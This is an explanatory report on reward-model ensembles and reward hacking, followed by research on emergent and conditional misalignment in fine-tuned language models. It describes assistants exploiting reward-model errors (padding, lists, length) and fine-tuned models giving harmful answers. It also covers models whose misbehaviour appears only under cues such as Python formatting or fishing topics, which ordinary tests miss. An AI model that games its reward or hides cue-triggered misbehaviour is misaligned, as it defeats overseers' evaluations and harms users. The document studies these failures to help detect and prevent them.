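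One study tested whether preference data leave reward models free to differ in serious ways. The researchers pre-trained T5, a language model from Google, with five different seeds at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. At the largest size, average accuracy on held-out comparisons was 71.4% for summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% for an assistant's helpfulness. The standard deviations between models were only 0.8 and 0.6 percentage points.

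### How optimisation creates its own distribution shift

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score can be treated as the answer's true quality plus an error. If 64 answers are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest score belongs to the answer with the largest error, which is about 2.3 on average. A second reward model's error on that answer would average 0 if the two models' errors were independent, and about 1.2 if they had a correlation of 0.5.

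A reward model can be accurate on typical answers and still be badly wrong about the ones it selects. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it trains the assistant to regularly produce answers that the reward model overrates, including some unlike anything in the preference data. This can happen even when the users and their questions stay the same. Researchers call the result reward hacking, or overoptimisation.

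Eisenstein and colleagues saw this effect when they picked the best of 64 summaries with one of the largest reward models and scored the winner with others.

| Scored by | Typical summary | Best of 64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model that picked it | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Models with the same pre-training seed | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Models with other pre-training seeds | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

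The gain was 89% as large when measured by reward models with the same pre-training seed, and 76% as large when measured by models with other pre-training seeds. For the two smaller model sizes, the figures for other pre-training seeds were 80% and 74%, so using larger reward models did not eliminate this shortfall. Even the part of the gain that the other models also found may not be real, because all the models may overrate the same summaries.

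Two reward models with different pre-training seeds picked the same summary out of 64 26% of the time, compared with 43% when they shared a pre-training seed. The reward models' rankings of the assistant's summaries also grew less alike during reinforcement learning. They disagreed most when the researchers only weakly penalised departures from the assistant's original behaviour.

### What averaging over seeds can correct

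In Kim and colleagues' experiments, ensembles of language models made better use of scarce text. Ensembles of reward models are meant to stop the assistant from exploiting the errors of a single reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models that differed in their pre-training seeds with ensembles of five that shared one pre-training run and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds.

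When the largest reward models chose the best of 64 summaries, the chosen summary beat one from the unoptimised system 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the fine-tuning ensemble and 90.0% with the pre-training ensemble. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the ensembles' errors. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on these preferences. Both kinds of ensemble again beat single models. The pre-training ensemble was significantly better than the fine-tuning one for summaries, but not for helpfulness.

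The differences were much larger in reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models. The next table gives the average helpfulness score from the larger reward model at different strengths of the penalty for departing from the original assistant.

| Penalty | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pre-training ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
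| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the choice of reward model hardly mattered. As the penalty weakened, the assistant could exploit errors more freely, and the pre-training ensemble kept a far better score than the other two, though its score also fell at the weakest setting.

An invented example with three reward models shows what averaging can and can't do.

| Answer | True quality | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average |
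|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Off topic | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Padded list | 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Used alone, Model 1 would choose the off-topic answer. The other two models don't share that error, so the average puts the off-topic answer last. But all three overrate the padded list, and the average ranks it first. A more cautious rule that uses the lowest of the three scores would also choose the list, because its lowest score is 2.4 and the correct answer's is 1.9. The models agree closely about the list, so measuring their disagreement would not reveal the error.

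If m reward models have errors with variance s² and every pair of errors has correlation c, the variance of their average is

s²·(c + (1 − c)/m)

If c = 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.6·s², and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5·s². Changing the pre-training seed lowers c, so it helps more than changing only the fine-tuning seed.

Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors that the reward models shared. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness with the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Lists were no more common among the preferred answers in that data than among the rejected ones. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the original post. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers,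 since a summary that makes fewer claims contains fewer errors.

People had slightly preferred longer summaries, and the reward models extended this weak pattern to lengths far beyond those in their training data. The lists are harder to explain, because nothing visible in the preference data favoured them. Three of the five reward models favoured lists on their own, and so did the ensemble. A shared inductive bias could produce this. Agreement between models trained from different seeds is therefore weak evidence that the data support a score, particularly for answers unlike those that people compared.

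### Reward-model disagreement since 2023

Later work supports the finding that accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't determine how a reward model performs under optimisation, and adds another reason for it. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a more accurate reward model can train an assistant less effectively within a fixed budget if it gives the assistant's answers nearly equal scores. Scores of 0.51 and 0.50 rank two answers in the same order as scores of 5 and 1, but provide a much weaker training signal. The best reward model also differed from one assistant to another, so no single accuracy figure could have identified it.

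Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models' scores for a single answer about the creators of Superman varied widely. That example alone is weak evidence, because raw scores can also differ by harmless offsets. Their remedy lets the assistant move further from its original behaviour where the variance between reward models is low. In a toy problem with three possible answers, it reduced the chance of ending up worse than at the start from 39% to 0.15%. The method's guarantee assumes that each score is the true reward plus independent noise, so it doesn't cover errors that all the models share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise argues that disagreement within any ensemble gives information only about the errors specific to each member.

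Theory also explains why averaging helps. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model is close to the true reward on the original assistant's answers, the gains from optimising against it carry over to the true reward. Averaging the scores of an ensemble of reward models brings the result closer to the true reward when their errors cancel.

Reward models built on different base models might vary more than those that differ only in seed. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, built reward models on Llama and Gemma, two families of open models, using identical preference data and settings. The Llama versions ranked words about achievement and freedom higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about love and friendship higher. Narrowing the gap took roughly 100,000 preference comparisons,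 and models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. Christian and colleagues stress that such differences are systematic, whereas those between seeds are idiosyncratic. Their tests used one-word answers, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would score a long reply.

Combining evaluators from different model families has not solved the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics and rewarded it according to how strongly four language models from different families, including the model being trained, endorsed its solutions. The average reward rose more smoothly than the reward from a single evaluator, but the share of correct answers improved only at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.

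Another idea is to collect the answers that exploited a reward model and train a new reward model on them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tried this, and the new model had about the same test accuracy as the original. Training against it again improved results on a separate benchmark at first, then worsened them while the reward kept rising. Most of the exploits were different from those found with the first model, so the researchers favour looking for new exploits during training and penalising them as they appear.

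## Narrow and broad solutions in fine-tuned language models

Developers often fine-tune a finished language model, training it further on a small set of examples to teach it a new task or style. They expect the rest of its behaviour to stay much the same. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found an exception when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, a result the researchers called emergent misalignment. Experts surveyed before publication had not predicted it.

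The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by fine-tuning models on bad advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Good advice on the same subjects did not cause it. They also produced it by reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score for each answer. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree after fine-tuning on bad advice. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning merely makes a model forget its safety training.

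### Two solutions to one training set

If the fine-tuning data consist entirely of bad medical advice, a model that gives bad advice only on medicine fits them, and so does one that gives bad advice on everything. Testing on held-out medical questions can't distinguish the two. The two-parameter model had the same problem when every input's second number was twice its first.

The ambiguity doesn't require many adjustable parameters. Developers often freeze the original model and train only a low-rank adapter, a small addition to its weight matrices. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, a rank-one adapter consists of two lists of 5,000 numbers, a and b. It adds

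b·(a·x)

to the layer's output for an input x. This takes 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million, yet one such adapter can be enough to cause emergent misalignment. A steering vector is simpler still. It is a single list of numbers that researchers add to the model's internal activations, whatever the input.

These small additions make the two solutions easier to compare, because researchers can lengthen, shorten or disturb them and measure how the loss changes. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda did this in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026).

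### Selecting the narrow solution

Soligo and colleagues first had to obtain a narrow solution, since ordinary training gave them the broad one. They added a penalty for changed behaviour elsewhere:

total loss = loss on the bad advice + λ·(KL divergence from the original model on other subjects)

The KL divergence is the measure used earlier to compare language models with different seeds, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages changes to the model's answers on other subjects but not to its medical answers. Training with this penalty produced a model that gave bad advice mainly on medical questions, so the model can represent the narrow solution.

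The penalty's effect depends on the data it is computed on. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, computed it on the fine-tuning examples. They also tried mixing in 5% good examples on general subjects, choosing those that misaligned models predicted much worse than an aligned model did. The table gives the share of harmful answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, first on general questions and then on the subject it was fine-tuned on.

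| Trained subject | Ordinary fine-tuning | KL penalty on the training data | Selected good examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% / 51.6% | 0.4% / 25.7% | 0.3% / 52.8% |
| Law | 25.3% / 22.7% | 2.2% / 8.7% | 0.8% / 21.7% |
| Medicine | 19.8% / 51.7% | 1.6% / 35.8% | 1.5% / 52.4% |
| Security | 26.3% / 16.8% | 2.0% / 6.6% | 1.3% / 18.2% |

The researchers' penalty reduced the broad effect, but it also held back the behaviour the data taught. It could also block harmless learning. When the researchers swapped the meanings of arithmetic signs, a model with ordinary fine-tuning got 30% of the problems right at the first altered level, while the penalised model got none right.

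The selected examples did much better, removing most of the broad effect while leaving the narrow behaviour intact. Similarly, one more example with a different ratio would have determined both weights in the two-parameter model. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern is the same for all four subjects.

### Efficiency and stability

Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow and broad solutions on efficiency (the loss a solution reaches at a given parameter norm) and stability (how little the loss rises after a random perturbation of the parameters). The broad solution did better on both. The narrow solution also depended on the penalty. Kaczér and colleagues point out that a little further training without it was enough for the misalignment to spread again.

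A toy model with two parameters shows how these findings could be connected. Let b be the strength of a broad change and n the strength of a narrow one. The tendency to give bad advice is 2b + n on medical questions and 2b on all others. Training uses only medical questions, so the loss is e^(−(2b + n)).

| Solution | b | n | Norm | Training loss | Tendency elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.018 | 4 |
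| Narrow, same norm | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.135 | 0 |
| Narrow, same loss | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.018 | 0 |

The broad solution is more efficient because each unit of b has twice the effect of a unit of n. A penalty on the tendency elsewhere would hold b at zero, so training would increase only n. If we remove the penalty at b = 0 and n = 4, some loss remains, and training on it increases b twice as fast as n. By the time n has risen by 0.5, b has risen by 1 and the tendency elsewhere has gone from 0 to 2.

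The stability comparison depends on how the perturbation is scaled. A random change equal to a tenth of the solution's norm typically alters the medical tendency by about 0.3 for the broad solution and 0.6 for the narrow one with the same loss. If both solutions receive a perturbation of the same absolute size, the difference disappears. In this linear example, measuring stability therefore adds no information beyond efficiency. The two measures could carry separate information in a real network, which isn't linear.

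### Does efficiency explain the choice?

In the invented model, the broad solution's greater efficiency and stability nearly explain why gradient descent finds it, but the outcome also depends on the optimiser. Starting from zero, gradient descent reaches a medical tendency of 4 at b = 1.6 and n = 0.8, where the tendency elsewhere is 3.2. Adam would move b and n at the same rate, as in the earlier regression example, and arrive at 1.33 for both. The tendency elsewhere would then be 2.67, a less broad outcome, although the efficiency of the two solutions is unchanged.

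The argument has a second gap, because Soligo and colleagues measured the efficiency of only the narrow solutions that their penalty produced, and another narrow solution might be more efficient. The models that Kaczér and colleagues trained with selected examples would be a natural comparison. The return to broad misalignment after the penalty ends is stronger evidence than either measure, because it shows which way training moves from a point where the narrow solution already works, but it doesn't show that efficiency is the reason.

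If training could easily settle in a narrow solution, changing the training schedule might be enough to find one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested this by fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice. Some schedules repeatedly raised the learning rate, which can push training out of one minimum and into another. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on general questions than the other.

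With only 24 test questions, the two runs in such a pair differed by up to 19 points out of 100. The largest gap among many pairs tends to reflect chance, though, and with 200 or more questions it shrank to between 1.5 and 4.1 points. Runs with lower training loss generally behaved worse on other subjects.

So they found no strong run that fitted the financial data equally well while staying clearly better elsewhere. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues, but it is weak evidence because it covers only one model and one data set. The researchers acknowledge that all the runs may have ended in the same minimum, and they didn't measure sharpness. Changing the schedule also leaves the training examples as ambiguous as before, whereas the selected examples in the earlier table made the broad solution fit worse.

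### The link to pre-training

Soligo and colleagues connect the efficiency of the broad solution to pre-training. They report that the broad direction influences the model's predictions on text like that used in pre-training more than the narrow direction does. If a model already has a strong internal direction for harmful characters, fine-tuning only needs to strengthen it. Fine-tuning may have to build a rule that applies only to medicine from weaker parts.

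Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, on part of GPT-4o's pre-training data. Strengthening one feature, which they call a "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text connected with such features in four open models and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

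*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes that there is one general direction for misalignment. In one model, the directions extracted after training on bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar, with a cosine of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). The medical and insecure-code directions were almost unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction instead raised the rate from 4.5% to 15.3%. The broad solution that Soligo and colleagues describe may therefore be one of several, depending on the training data.

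### How the form of the data changes the result

Li and colleagues also changed the format of training examples while keeping their content, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. If the model learned to "be harmful" only from the harmful content, changing the format would not be expected to have such a large effect.

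To find out which questions the misalignment affects, they then measured how far the original model's internal representation of each question lay from the average representation of the training data. The closer a question was to that average, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. They grouped questions before averaging the scores and reported the correlation from the layer where it was strongest, so the correlation for individual questions is probably weaker. Even so, these models did not learn to give equally bad advice on every question.

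Answer length can also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and a second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again. They still reproduced emergent misalignment, so their result mainly weakens claims that models recover from it quickly and lastingly.

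### What counts as broad

Most studies use a language model as a judge to score answers to at most a few dozen questions. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same set of answers with different judges and slightly different cut-off rules, and the share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a model on harmless but odd data, such as unpopular tastes in art and music, and found rates of 4.5% and 5.9%. A low rate of misaligned answers after training on bad advice may therefore have little to do with the advice being bad.

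Researchers also disagree about which answers count as emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice might answer an unrelated question, such as what its greatest wish is, by recommending a reckless investment. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, regard this as overfitting to the training subject. They reserve "emergent" for a general shift, such as hostility to people after training on financial advice. When they told the judge about the training data and asked it to apply this distinction, the measured rates of emergent misalignment fell.

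One of the researchers behind the original experiment replied that the distinction matters more for comparing the effect's strength between models than for showing that the effect exists. That seems right, and the distinction also matters when comparing narrow and broad solutions. A model that brings up finance at every opportunity carries its training subject into new questions without being generally hostile, but a loose test would classify it as broadly misaligned.

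Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, applied a strict definition to eight models and 13 data sets. Both the question and the harmful content had to lie outside the trained subject. They tested eight kinds of behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and expressed each change as a share of the possible increase:

(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

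A rise from 20% to 40% therefore counts as 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Averaged over behaviours and data sets, the change ranged from 0.565 for the most affected model to 0.001 for the least, with no clear relation to model size. Fine-tuning on good answers to the same questions had almost no effect. The phenomenon still appears under the strict definition, though not in every model. The least affected model has an unusual architecture, and the adapters covered only part of it, which may explain its result.

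The usual single score also misses some differences in behaviour. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the original eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on those questions, although their discrimination measure had risen by 0.18. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination with only one seed, so chance in training may explain some of the differences between models.

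### Misalignment that ordinary questions miss

A fine-tuned model can also learn a third solution, between "bad advice on this subject" and "bad advice everywhere", which is to misbehave whenever a prompt resembles the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found this solution in models that seemed safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and good conversational answers. On ordinary questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But when they asked the same questions and told the model to write its answer as a piece of Python text, 22.3% of answers were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the training data.

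The cue can also be a topic. After training on recipes that were harmful only if they contained fish, a model gave no misaligned answers to a remark about boredom on a road trip. When the remark mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

Later training on good examples has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues reported that 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused, as measured on their questions. Dubiński and colleagues still found misalignment after 10,000 good examples when the prompts contained cues related to code. The selected examples that worked well for Kaczér and colleagues may also have left some conditional misalignment, which their general test could have missed because it had only eight questions, each in three formats.

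Good behaviour on the trained task shows that the model has learned it, but gives almost no information about other subjects, because a narrow and a broad solution can score equally well on the task. The developer therefore has to compare the fine-tuned model with the original on other subjects. The work of Li and colleagues suggests starting with questions that the original model represents as similar to the training data, and that of Dubiński and colleagues suggests repeating harmless questions in the format and vocabulary of the training examples. Finding no difference makes the broad solution less likely, but an untested cue could still reveal one. The developer also has to repeat the comparison after any further fine-tuning, since a narrow solution that depended on a penalty may be lost when the model is trained without it.
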